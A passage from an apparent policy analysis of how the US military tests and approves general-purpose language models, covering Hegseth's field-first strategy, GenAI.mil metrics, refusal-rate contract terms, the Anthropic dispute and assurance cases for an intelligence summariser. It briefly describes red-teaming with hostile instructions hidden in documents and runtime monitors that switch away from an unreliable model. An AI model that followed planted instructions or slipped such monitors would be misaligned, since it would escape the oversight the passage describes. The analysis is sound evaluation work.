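Khlaaf replies that speed is no advantage when accuracy is 30% to 60%, and that deploying such a system is little different from indiscriminate targeting. She gives no source for the range, which resembles the reported figures for Maven's vision models. On the institute's website, she writes that generative AI often has about 50% accuracy. By her own reasoning about context, no single figure can describe the accuracy of a model with thousands of uses. She and West also claim that neural networks can't solve tasks outside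 their training data, which is too strong for the best current models.

Her point about speed doesn't depend on these figures. Suppose a targeting cell checks 100 possible targets a day and misjudges 5. With a model, it checks 1,000 and misjudges 100. The cell now makes more than nine times as many correct judgements, but also 20 times as many mistakes. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the people wrongly identified, so a threshold for targeting would need to limit the total number of mistakes as well as the rate.

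Fielding a model early can also make it hard to withdraw. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems. A model that turned out to be unsafe would presumably be just as hard to remove.

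The weakest part of Khlaaf and West's answer on delay is their refusal to judge AI against human performance. They reject the comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to approve a model merely for matching the average analyst. But if a model made half as many fatal mistakes as the people it assisted, keeping it out of use would lead to more deaths. Khlaaf and West could answer that benefits belong in the public debate that sets the threshold, and that an assessor should then check only whether the system meets that threshold.

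That debate would have to happen first, and Khlaaf and West acknowledge that agreeing on thresholds "can take years or decades". Until then, a strict version of their rule would bar general-purpose models from every use where an error could kill, even where the people now doing the work make more mistakes than the models would.

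## The case for fielding first and measuring use

In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered the Department of War to give its staff the leading commercial models without waiting for agreed thresholds or better testing rules, and to judge the models mostly by what happened once staff had them. He openly accepted the danger, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean making a model behave as people intend. The strategy was one of three memoranda of that date that together set a wartime pace for AI, data and innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's client alert, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

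### Why speed might matter more than testing

Hegseth treats military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." If a rival gives its officers a useful tool a year earlier, they also gain a year of practice with it.

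Models also improve so quickly that a tester who spent a year on a chat model would probably be reporting on one that its vendor had already replaced. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because the lead in the industry changes every month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

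Another argument is that users find uses that no requirements office would think of, and find them faster than an office could write requirements. In the five months to May 2026, GenAI.mil deployed more than 60,000 agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out a task in several steps. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, gave this figure in written testimony to Congress (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Some agents search the U.S. Code for legal requirements, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

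Project Maven gives this approach some support. Stanley recalls that older programs too often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers worked alongside analysts and learned that even excellent vision models were useless to people switching between eight disconnected screens. A recall test on stored video would not have shown this. But Maven had one clear task, and it is harder to judge success from the feedback of GenAI.mil's users.

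Waiting has a cost, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose that a drafting tool saves b hours a week, and that testing would delay it by t weeks. Let p be the chance that testing would find a serious fault, and h the harm that the fault would otherwise do, in hours of extra work. Fielding first is the better choice if

b · t > p · h

If the tool would save 10,000 officers an hour a week each, delaying it for a 26-week test would lose 260,000 hours. With an even chance of a fault that would take 100,000 hours to fix, testing would save only 50,000 hours on average. The department should therefore field the tool and fix any fault later.

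This reasoning is sound for most office work, where the harm is modest and usually reversible. It is much weaker when an error could kill, because a death can't be measured in hours of work or reversed by an update. Hegseth applied the same rule to both kinds of work. His seven lead projects include GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which covers decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

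### What the strategy counts as success

The memorandum contains five criteria for judging AI projects and models, all of which CDAO has to turn into measures.

| Criterion | What CDAO must measure | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment speed | How fast the seven lead projects field their tools | Users got the tools early |
| Cycle time | How long an operational process takes | The process became faster |
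| Usage | How much people use each AI system | People opened the tool |
| Mission impact | How the system affects missions | The mission went better, if somebody has defined "better" |
| Objectivity | How a model performs on benchmarks due within 90 days | The answers were free of ideological slant |

Hegseth set no target value for any of them. Only mission impact resembles the requirement for the vehicle finder, because it measures what the tool achieved.

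Usage and mission impact matter most because the department is to use mainly these two measures to decide which AI efforts to fund and which to retire. Usage figures can be taken from server logs with almost no effort, but measuring mission impact requires knowing how well the work went before the tool arrived. A project leader who must report monthly will find usage much easier to report, and also has a reason to increase it, for example by making the tool a compulsory step in a routine task.

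The department could measure mission impact well by giving a new tool to randomly chosen offices first. Suppose that 4% of fuel orders contain an error without the tool and 3% with it. If testers compared about 5,300 orders from offices with the tool and as many from offices without it, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more orders if errors cluster in a few offices. An organisation with 3 million potential users could collect that many orders quickly, and this is the best reason to think that fielding early can produce good evidence. However, the department opened GenAI.mil to everyone at once, which left no comparison group. It could still introduce new models and features in stages.

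The strategy also makes it easier to skip tests before fielding. Hegseth ordered the removal of "blockers to" a list of items that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles, though a more generous reading is that he meant to remove obstacles to testing, such as a lack of data.

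Michael's office runs the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive most of the department's own testing rules. Michael also receives the lead projects' monthly progress reports, so the official who wants the projects to move quickly oversees the board that can excuse them from a test. DOT&E's independence is meant to avoid this kind of arrangement.

### What the GenAI.mil figures measure

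The public results so far are mostly counts of users. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at the launch in December 2025. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave a different account in September, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). He said 80,000 people were using generative AI of any kind when the second Trump administration took office, almost a year before GenAI.mil opened, and that only about 500,000 of the 1.7 million people who had since used the site did so nearly every day.

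Two days later, Graham reported 2 million users in one week, which doesn't fit either, since a weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the site. Mazol's total may have been out of date. Kelley had reported almost 1.7 million users in early July, before ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Whatever the reason, a department that funds projects based on usage needs one definition of a user.

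The table sorts the main published figures by what they measure.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil | Harper | Adoption |
| About 500,000 use it nearly every day | Harper | Adoption, and perhaps usefulness |
| The site has deployed over 60,000 agents | Stanley | Adoption |
| Some contract awards take 45 days, down from years | Stanley | Speed of buying |
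| Targeting coordination takes hours, down from weeks | Stanley | Speed at a task |
| US forces struck upwards of 13,000 targets | Stanley | Volume of activity |

None of these figures gives an error rate. The 500,000 regular users are the best evidence that the site is useful, because people with a choice rarely return every day to a tool that wastes their time. But some users have little choice. One official told Vincent about an "edict" that everyone on the official's team must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule was meant to make people learn, which is reasonable, but it raises usage even if the work gets worse.

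The agent count has a similar problem. Another official put the number at 100,000, perhaps including agents that people built and never used. Both figures give equal weight to an agent that fills in travel forms and one that advises on the law of armed conflict, though a mistake by the second could be far more serious.

A different official gave Vincent an unfavourable comparison that is closer to a task measure. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription, and blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents, email integration and programming access. The complaint about agents is odd given the counts above, and may reflect what this official's account allowed. The time saving is one person's estimate, but unlike the user totals, it compares the same work on two systems. It supports Hegseth's view that staff need better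 tools, but also suggests that the first nine months delivered less than the totals imply.

ChatGPT and Grok arrived later than the department had planned. Vincent recounts that officials said at the December launch that other models would soon join Gemini, but these two went live almost nine months later. The department spent months on the security testing of ChatGPT that Tucker mentions, even though security approvals are among the things Hegseth wants to speed up. The department evidently accepts delay for some checks, and could in principle accept it for a check on the quality of answers.

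The case for learning from use also depends on someone collecting the lessons. GAO recommended that the department require officials to collect them systematically for AI purchases, and the department agreed. At the time of GAO's review, an office that found a model unreliable for some tasks had no sure way to warn the next buyer.

Cost may force the department to define uses more precisely. At the September conference that Harper covered, Stanley worried about a shortage of computing capacity and wanted models that are "fit for purpose" and the right size for their use, so that they would be cheaper to run. Nobody can tell whether a smaller model is good enough for a job without deciding what the job is and how many mistakes are acceptable.

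### What the targeting figures measure

Stanley made the most striking claims of success in his testimony of May 14, 2026. He credited the Maven Smart System and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of Operation Epic Fury. He said that daily consumption of AI data had grown eightfold and the number of users fourfold, and that the question was now "not whether it works, but rather how it can be scaled".

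Stanley said the systems compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Both figures could be true of different steps, since software might match a sensor report to a known object in seconds while planners still need hours to agree on a list. He did not say where either measurement starts and stops, so nobody outside the department can check the figures or compare them with the next campaign.

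Cycle time at least measures performance at a task, and speed matters when a missile launcher is about to move, but it doesn't show how the time was saved. A cell could halve its time by improving its software or by dropping a check. The number of targets struck depends on aircraft, munitions and orders as well as software, and it doesn't show how many were the right targets. If 1% of the 13,000 had been misidentified, US forces would have struck the wrong thing 130 times despite human review.

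Stanley also said, without giving a number, that advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone. The department may have secret accuracy figures, and it has good reasons not to tell an enemy which objects its models confuse. It could still give Congress an error rate in a classified annex. It could also say publicly that such a rate exists and that somebody set a limit for it before the campaign, which would reveal very little.

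### What objectivity would mean in a test

Objectivity is the only criterion in the strategy that concerns the content of a model's answers. Hegseth wants models that are free of ideological slant and give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts", and CDAO's benchmarks were due by April 9, 2026. The October guidance on buying AI also calls for truth and neutrality.

Truthfulness and neutrality need different tests. A tester can check truthfulness by asking factual questions and comparing the answers with a key. To check neutrality, the tester might write 200 pairs of mirrored requests, such as a speech for raising the defence budget and one for cutting it, and have graders look for differences in quality or willingness. The two qualities can conflict. If one party is right about a fact, a truthful answer will look slanted to a grader who expects balance, so the buyer has to decide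 which quality takes priority.

Such a benchmark might also miss the biases that matter most to an intelligence officer. A model trained on public text could overrate an enemy's missile because the enemy advertises it heavily. That error is unrelated to American politics, so mirrored political questions wouldn't detect it.

### How contracts set criteria

The developer of a commercial model restricts its use in two ways. The usage policy sets contractual limits on what customers may do with the model, and training leads the model to refuse some requests. Hegseth gave the department's head of acquisition until July 8, 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. These terms override the usage policy but don't change the model's trained behaviour.

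The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the public version of ChatGPT refused when asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A new contract term would not change that answer, so OpenAI would have to supply a different version of the model or different instructions.

The department apparently wanted such a version. A contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The department also says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, although a government lawyer had initially confirmed that the document was the final version. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over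 copyright, had not received the full final text. The document is therefore fair evidence of what the department asked for, but it doesn't reliably show what OpenAI agreed to.

A refusal rate is easy to measure, but a useful requirement would set separate limits for needless refusals and for improper help. Suppose that staff send 1,000 requests, of which 980 are lawful and 20 are not. One model refuses 49 of the lawful requests and 16 of the unlawful ones, for a refusal rate of 6.5%. Another refuses nothing and so scores better, at 0%, but it helps with all 20 unlawful requests. Testers would also need lawyers to judge which requests are lawful, because the legality of a strike may depend on who is in the building, and the request may not mention that.

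"Any lawful use" is also the widest operational envelope a contract could declare. But it defines only what staff are allowed to try. For example, staff may lawfully use a language model to estimate a bridge's load limit, even if the estimate is wrong.

The contracts may contain better criteria that the public can't see. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's amended contract of February 27, 2026 has a heading for testing, evaluating and refining its models, but the government blacked out the text below it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more open about working with the four companies to understand how they test their models.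 When he ran the centre, he felt he owed the public an account of testing, without the sensitive details.

The readable parts of the contracts show close cooperation. They provide for "iterative refinement" of the models and allow the companies to receive benchmark datasets for the department's own uses. This should help developers find and fix the models' weaknesses in military use. But the department would still need an independent test dataset that the companies never receive. The companies also forecast the risks of their own products, which Khlaaf described to The Intercept as a conflict of interest.

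### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" terms led to an open break with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used in classified systems. The company had loosened its usage policy for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the following events from a court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

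Anthropic was worried about both of the prohibited uses and wanted the contract to rule them out, in effect setting an outer limit on the operational envelope. The department objected that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. That is a legitimate worry for anyone who relies on test results, since a vendor that can change a model can make earlier results worthless. But it applies to any vendor with that power, whatever its policy on weapons.

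Neither side's public case depended on how well Claude did its work. Defending the replacements in September, Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Preference and speed fit the strategy's criteria, but they don't show which model made fewer mistakes. He said the move of classified work was about 90% complete, roughly a week after the original 180 days had ended.

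Other companies quickly took Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The Intercept concludes that the deal still allows any use the government considers legal. By May 1 the department had contracts for classified work with seven companies, including Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026).

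The courts have split, partly because the department used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

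Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have followed, so the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

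## The case for approving one bounded use at a time

The department could approve a general-purpose model for one declared use at a time, and never for general use. This would avoid both waiting years for agreed thresholds and giving the model to everyone at once. Each approval would name the task, the inputs, the users and the thresholds, much as the requirement for the vehicle finder does. ChatGPT might then have approval to summarise maintenance logs but not to plan convoys, although it can attempt both.

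This position combines parts of the other two. Khlaaf and West have good reason to insist that general evidence about a model can't show that it is safe for a particular job. Hegseth's impatience is also reasonable for most office work. Once the task is fixed, testers can look for an oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct), and officials can choose a threshold that fits the possible harm.

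Existing policy leans toward approving one use at a time. A Department of Defense instruction on modelling and simulation requires programs to have their models and data "accredited for a specific intended use", which means that an official formally accepts them for that purpose. The department's guidebook on developmental testing applies this rule to machine-learning models and their data. A program that buys a commercial language model can't fully comply, because the vendor keeps the training data secret. The program could still accredit its own test data and the model's behaviour in one use.

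### How an assurance case works

The usual way to justify such an approval is an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them.

A claim has to be specific enough for evidence to disprove it, such as "at most 1% of the summariser's summaries omit a critical fact" rather than "the summariser is reliable". Evidence can include test results, design documents, red-team attacks and user trials.

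The connecting argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to neglect. Suppose graders find no missing facts in 299 summaries, and the program uses that result to support a claim about next month's summaries. The program has to assume that next month's reports will resemble the test reports, that the graders notice omissions, and that neither the model nor its instructions will change. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge each one separately.

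Three questions in the Department of Defense guidebook make a good first layer of claims. They ask whether a system will dependably do its job well, whether it will dependably avoid doing undesirable things, and whether the people paired with it will dependably use it correctly. For a tool that summarises intelligence reports, the case might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Connecting argument | Main doubt |
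|---|---|---|---|
| It summarises well | Graders find no omitted critical fact in 299 summaries | The test reports are a random sample of the reports it will receive | Graders may miss omissions |
| It does nothing harmful | A red team hides hostile instructions in reports and fails to misdirect it | It can read one report and return text, and has no other powers | The red team may not have thought of the right attack |
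| Analysts use it correctly | In a trial, ordinary analysts open the full report when they should | The trial had a normal workload | Habits may change as trust grows |

Assurance cases already have a role in defence testing. Safety authorities have to clear a system before service members can take part in an operational test, and under the guidebook they are expected to rely on assurance case documents to do so. The Pentagon's job description for AI testers, DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, includes building these cases for buyers, commanders and operators. Each group needs different information, and operators, for instance, mostly need to know when to distrust the tool.

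A program seeking approval has a reason to collect only favourable evidence, so someone outside the program should look for flaws in its argument before an official accepts it. Even a sound argument won't establish whether 1% is the right limit, because that depends on how much harm an omission would do.

### Fitting the measures to the use

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced a set of testing frameworks covering the model by itself, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and operational testing. Under the model-testing framework, dated April 2024, developers define their metrics before training and later check the finished model against mission objectives. The framework also calls for records that help ensure a team has tested the model for "key use cases and operational contexts". A program that buys a commercial language model joins this process at the final check,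 so it has to go back and define the metrics itself.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the framework bases the test strategy on whether a model learns from labelled examples, unlabelled data or rewards. Developers of language models may use all three, so the framework gives their testers little guidance.

The guidebook is more useful on matching a metric to a mission. In one of its examples, a contract rewards the developer of a chemical weapons detector only for detecting attacks, so the detector may raise too many false alarms for troops to use it. The guidebook warns against combining two kinds of error in a single score. The common F1 score, for example, gives precision and recall equal weight, but commanders rarely consider them equally important. The guidebook also recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because a model can do well on a random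 sample and still fail badly on a few unusual inputs.

The guidebook describes testing of generative models as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later releases. It notes that, besides measuring how well a model does the specified task, testers may have to find out which other tasks it does reliably. The Department of Defense web page on testing AI still directs testers to the guidebook because the testing office has no formally approved policy yet.

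The guidebook also cautions that fixing evaluation criteria too early can interfere with development, which supports CNAS's advice to keep revising the metrics. CNAS wants program offices to revise them in a continuing dialogue with testers and operators. It also wants testers to share case studies, so that they build up the kind of experience they already have with crewed aircraft.

A program can revise its metrics and still follow the safety engineers' rule that a threshold must come before the evidence, provided it makes the revisions during development, freezes the metrics before the final test and runs that test on fresh reports. If analysts trying an early version of the summariser notice that it turns "possibly moved" into "moved", the team should add expressions of doubt to its list of critical facts. But if the team decides, after the tool fails the final test, that three of the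 four omitted facts weren't critical, the team has changed the standard to fit the result.

### A summariser for intelligence reports

Suppose that an intelligence office receives 400 reports a day and its analysts have time to read 100. The office wants a language model to summarise all of them, so that analysts can choose which to read in full. All the figures here are invented, but a success criterion for this use could look like this:

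| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Summarise one report in at most 150 words, to help an analyst decide whether to read it |
| Permitted documents | Finished reports in English, two to ten pages long, on ground forces in one region |
| Excluded documents | Raw intercepts, machine translations, maps and bundles of several reports |
| Oracle | Analysts' list of critical facts, and the report itself |
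| Unsupported statements | At most 2% of summaries contain one |
| Omitted critical facts | At most 1% of summaries omit one |

The claim in the assurance case is that a named version of the model, with fixed instructions, meets both thresholds on the permitted documents. Both thresholds are measured in summaries rather than individual statements, which avoids the ambiguity of a requirement for "95% accuracy".

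Two analysts each list the critical facts in every test report before they see the summary, because seeing it first would probably make them overlook facts that it omits. A fact is critical if leaving it out could change whether an analyst opens the report. Examples are a unit's arrival near a border and a warning that the source is unreliable. A third analyst settles any differences between the lists. A grader then checks that the summary includes every listed fact and that the report supports every statement in the summary.

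Omissions have the stricter of the two limits because they are harder to notice. An analyst who doubts a statement can look it up in the report, but a missing fact gives the analyst no reason to look. The word limit is needed because a tool that copied the whole report would otherwise pass with no errors of either kind.

Testing the 1% omission limit at 95% confidence requires 299 summaries, all without omissions, by the method used for the trucks. The same summaries can also test the 2% limit on unsupported statements, and that test allows one summary to contain such a statement.

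This calculation assumes that graders catch every omission. If they catch only 80%, a tool that omits a critical fact in 1.25% of summaries will appear to do so in 1%, because 0.8 × 1.25% = 1%. Finding no omissions in 299 summaries then supports a limit of only 1.25%. To support the original 1% limit, the program would need to find no omissions in 373 summaries, or have a second grader check every summary. Two graders who each catch 80% would together catch 96% if their mistakes were independent, and 311 summaries would be enough. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since both are likely to miss the subtlest omissions.

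The program can measure how often its graders notice a missing critical fact by deleting one from each of 50 good summaries and mixing these in with the rest. If the graders catch 40 of the 50, their estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 67%, the test supports a limit of only about 1.5%.

Even a tool that meets the 1% limit could omit a critical fact from four of the day's 400 summaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many critical facts the office misses now. Analysts currently leave 300 reports unread, perhaps choosing which to read by title, and may miss far more. Testers could have analysts write summaries under normal time pressure and grade them the same way as the tool's. If analysts omitted a critical fact from 3% of their summaries, a 1% limit would exclude a tool that did so in 1.5%, even though it made the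 error half as often.

Random sampling won't reveal the tool's worst failures. Testers should also choose difficult reports, such as one that corrects an earlier report or one that puts its main finding in a footnote. They can also make small changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and check that the summary keeps the same critical facts. The guidebook calls this metamorphic testing. Testers should tally these cases separately, because a set of deliberately hard reports doesn't give the error rate on ordinary ones.

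### The military medicine test

CDAO tried something similar in the pilot in which clinicians and analysts compared three language models for military medicine. The pilot took place in the fall of 2024, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). It covered two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot.

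DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) gives the fullest account of the exercise's design. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise with CDAO. The participants were volunteers from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the services. They wrote requests that imitated real work, such as summarising a patient's record, but used fictional patients. The organisers hid the models' names so that opinions of a company wouldn't affect the results. Internal and outside reviewers checked the plan beforehand.

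The participants reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics. Officials would tell DefenseScoop little more, so outsiders can't tell how the findings divide between the two uses or among the three models, or what share of attempts found a problem. If 200 participants had each made 20 attempts, 800 findings would mean a problem in 20% of attempts. With 100 attempts each, the figure would be 4%. As in any red-team test, neither figure would be the error rate in ordinary use.

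Naming the uses in advance made it clear whom CDAO should recruit as judges, but CDAO did not publish a threshold or approve a model. The two uses also differ a good deal, since a clinician can check a summary against the note it came from, while a chatbot may get questions on any part of medicine.

CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) quotes a press release saying the datasets would help evaluate future vendors for "alignment with performance expectations". Someone would still have to write those expectations. CDAO was also preparing a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

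A year later, the Defense Health Agency was more cautious with another clinical tool. The Military Health System reports that the agency gave "ambient listening" technology a limited release from October 31 to December 11, 2025. Such tools typically draft a clinical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. A limited release suits a bounded use because testers can compare the tool's drafts with the notes clinicians sign.

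### Shared standards of evidence

If each service sets its own rules for evidence, a second service may repeat much of the first one's work. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes a joint certification board, led by the head of CDAO, with three levels of scrutiny:

| Tier | Examples | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low risk | Chatbots, document summaries, administrative work | Automated checks within 72 hours |
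| 2: mission support | Aids to intelligence analysis, logistics, predictive maintenance | 15-day review of a model that another service has certified |
| 3: safety-critical | Targeting, autonomous weapons, combat systems | A full assurance case under joint authority |

Matching the effort to the possible harm is sensible, but these tiers sort tools partly by what they do, and the harm depends on what people do with the output. The intelligence summariser fits both of the first two tiers, since it summarises documents and helps analysts. If listing the facts and grading takes an hour and a half of staff time per summary, the 299 summaries need about 450 hours. Finishing within Tier 1's three working days would take 19 people, so in practice a Tier 1 review would skip the human graders. The summariser belongs in Tier 2, and the first service to certify it would still need to do the full test.

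Tier 3 is the strictest level of scrutiny and would apply to a language model used in targeting. Courtney would have Tier 3 assurance cases follow the Department of Defense manual on AI testing, but that manual excludes generative AI.

Courtney also wants each model to come with an "AI bill of materials". It would describe the model and its data, and include the training history, security test results and the government's rights to use each part. A commercial vendor would probably leave much of the training history blank. For language models, the package should also contain the approved use, the rules for identifying critical facts and the graded summaries. The Navy could then reuse the Army's grading rules and security tests for its own summariser, and test that summariser on a new sample of reports about ships.

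Courtney gives no cost estimate for the board and expects the services to resist it. As a remedy, Courtney proposes returning certification to the services if the board misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

### When users leave the approved use

People will try a convenient tool on whatever task they have. An analyst who likes the summariser may paste in a raw intercept or ask what the enemy will do next. The test results cover neither use, but the tool will probably produce a fluent answer in both cases.

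Software can prevent much of this. The office could give analysts a button beside each report instead of a chat window, so that the model receives only reports from the approved database, with fixed instructions. A simple program could check each report's language and length and send any outside the limits to a person. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a more general version, called runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a more dependable alternative when the model can't be relied on. The guidebook warns that the monitor and the switch need testing too.

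Training helps with the rest. Under one of CDAO's frameworks, testers evaluate how well users know a system's limits. For example, testers could show analysts 20 documents and ask which ones the summariser may process. Testers should also test the most likely forbidden uses, so that the training can include real examples of the tool failing.

The permitted reports may also change, for example when a new office starts writing them in a different style. A weekly check would catch a large decline. Suppose staff regrade 30 summaries a week, with graders who catch 80% of omissions. If the true omission rate rises from 1% to 5%, they have a 71% chance of finding at least one omission in the first week and a 91% chance within two weeks. They would also find at least one in about a fifth of weeks if the rate stayed at 1%, so a single omission should lead to a larger sample rather than an immediate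 shutdown. A check like this would be one of the "feedback loops" for refining models that CDAO asks teams about on its readiness page.

The most serious kind of drift is a change in how people use the output, which can happen even if the software and documents stay the same. The office approved the summaries to help readers choose which reports to read. After a few months, a busy commander may start reading only the summaries. An omission that once meant a report went unread for a day could now affect a decision about where to send troops. The software can't detect this change, but the office could track how often readers open the full reports and review the approval if that rate drops sharply. It couldn't track the use of summaries pasted into briefings, so an approval should specify who may act on the output, and commanders have to enforce that limit.

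### What twenty approvals would cost

Testing twenty uses separately, each with a 1% limit, requires grading 5,980 summaries or other outputs (20 × 299). At an hour and a half each, that is about 9,000 hours, or a year's work for five people. The department can manage this for twenty uses, but not for all of the more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil. Testing those would be a year's work for about 15,000 people, not counting any new tests needed after model updates.

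More tests also give bad tools more chances to pass by luck. A tool with a true omission rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If all twenty tools were that poor, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. To reduce that chance to 5%, the department would need 597 outputs for each use, or 11,940 in total.

Not every use needs such a strict limit, though. Suppose only five of the twenty could do serious harm, and a 10% limit is good enough for the other fifteen, which might include first drafts of newsletters. The total falls to 5 × 299 + 15 × 29 = 1,930 outputs, about a third of the original number. Low-risk uses might need no approval beyond a general rule that somebody checks the draft.

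Offices would save more work by sharing tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common repository of benchmarks and standard safety thresholds for buying AI. With a repository, each office wouldn't have to write its own test questions, although vendors might eventually train their models on any questions that became widely available. Standard thresholds would work for groups of similar uses, such as summaries that help people choose what to read. A single threshold for all summaries would repeat the mistake of approving a model for every use.

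Testing one model for many uses is also technically difficult. Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes a Pentagon study that developed a common testing framework using two cases, machine learning for radio signals and large language models. The study identifies a need for more research on balancing results across "multiple tasks with possibly competing objectives". An instruction to be more cautious may reduce invented facts in a model's summaries but also make it refuse useful requests for planning ideas. Separate approvals avoid part of this problem, because each use can have its own instructions and pass or fail result. But if the vendor adjusts the model itself to improve one use, the results for the other nineteen may no longer hold.

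### Whether the breadth survives

A critic could object that this approach defeats the purpose of buying a general-purpose model, because the department pays for a tool that can help with unexpected questions and then forbids staff to ask them. Many of the best uses may also be too small to justify a test, and an officer who needs help with an unusual spreadsheet at midnight won't apply for approval.

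This is a real loss, but the department would keep much of the general-purpose model's breadth. Such a model needs one contract and one main security approval, whereas twenty narrow models would need twenty training datasets and probably twenty contracts. Each new use of the general-purpose model adds mainly the work of defining and testing that use. If an office wants to summarise logistics reports, it can start testing within days.

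Staff could also keep a chat window for low-risk work and experiments. The department could learn from the logs which uses are common enough to justify testing. This would preserve most of what Hegseth hopes to gain from early fielding. Nobody would be allowed to rely on an unchecked answer from the chat window for a decision that could injure someone, break the law or waste a large sum.

That rule depends on users recognising such decisions in advance, which they sometimes won't. A request to tidy up a spreadsheet may seem harmless even when the spreadsheet contains fuel allocations. The approach helps even less with unexpected uses in combat, because there may be no time to test and having no answer may have serious consequences. A commander might reasonably accept such a use in an emergency, but should know that it hasn't been tested.

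## Do benchmark scores predict performance in military work?

Approving a model for one use at a time means writing and grading a new test for each use, and the test for the intelligence summariser would take about 450 hours. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to rank models. Vendors and researchers publish the scores, so buyers can get them with almost no work. When a model has no single task, its benchmark score is often the only number available, and officials may use it in place of the missing requirement. Hegseth's strategy, for instance, makes objectivity benchmarks a criterion for buying any model.

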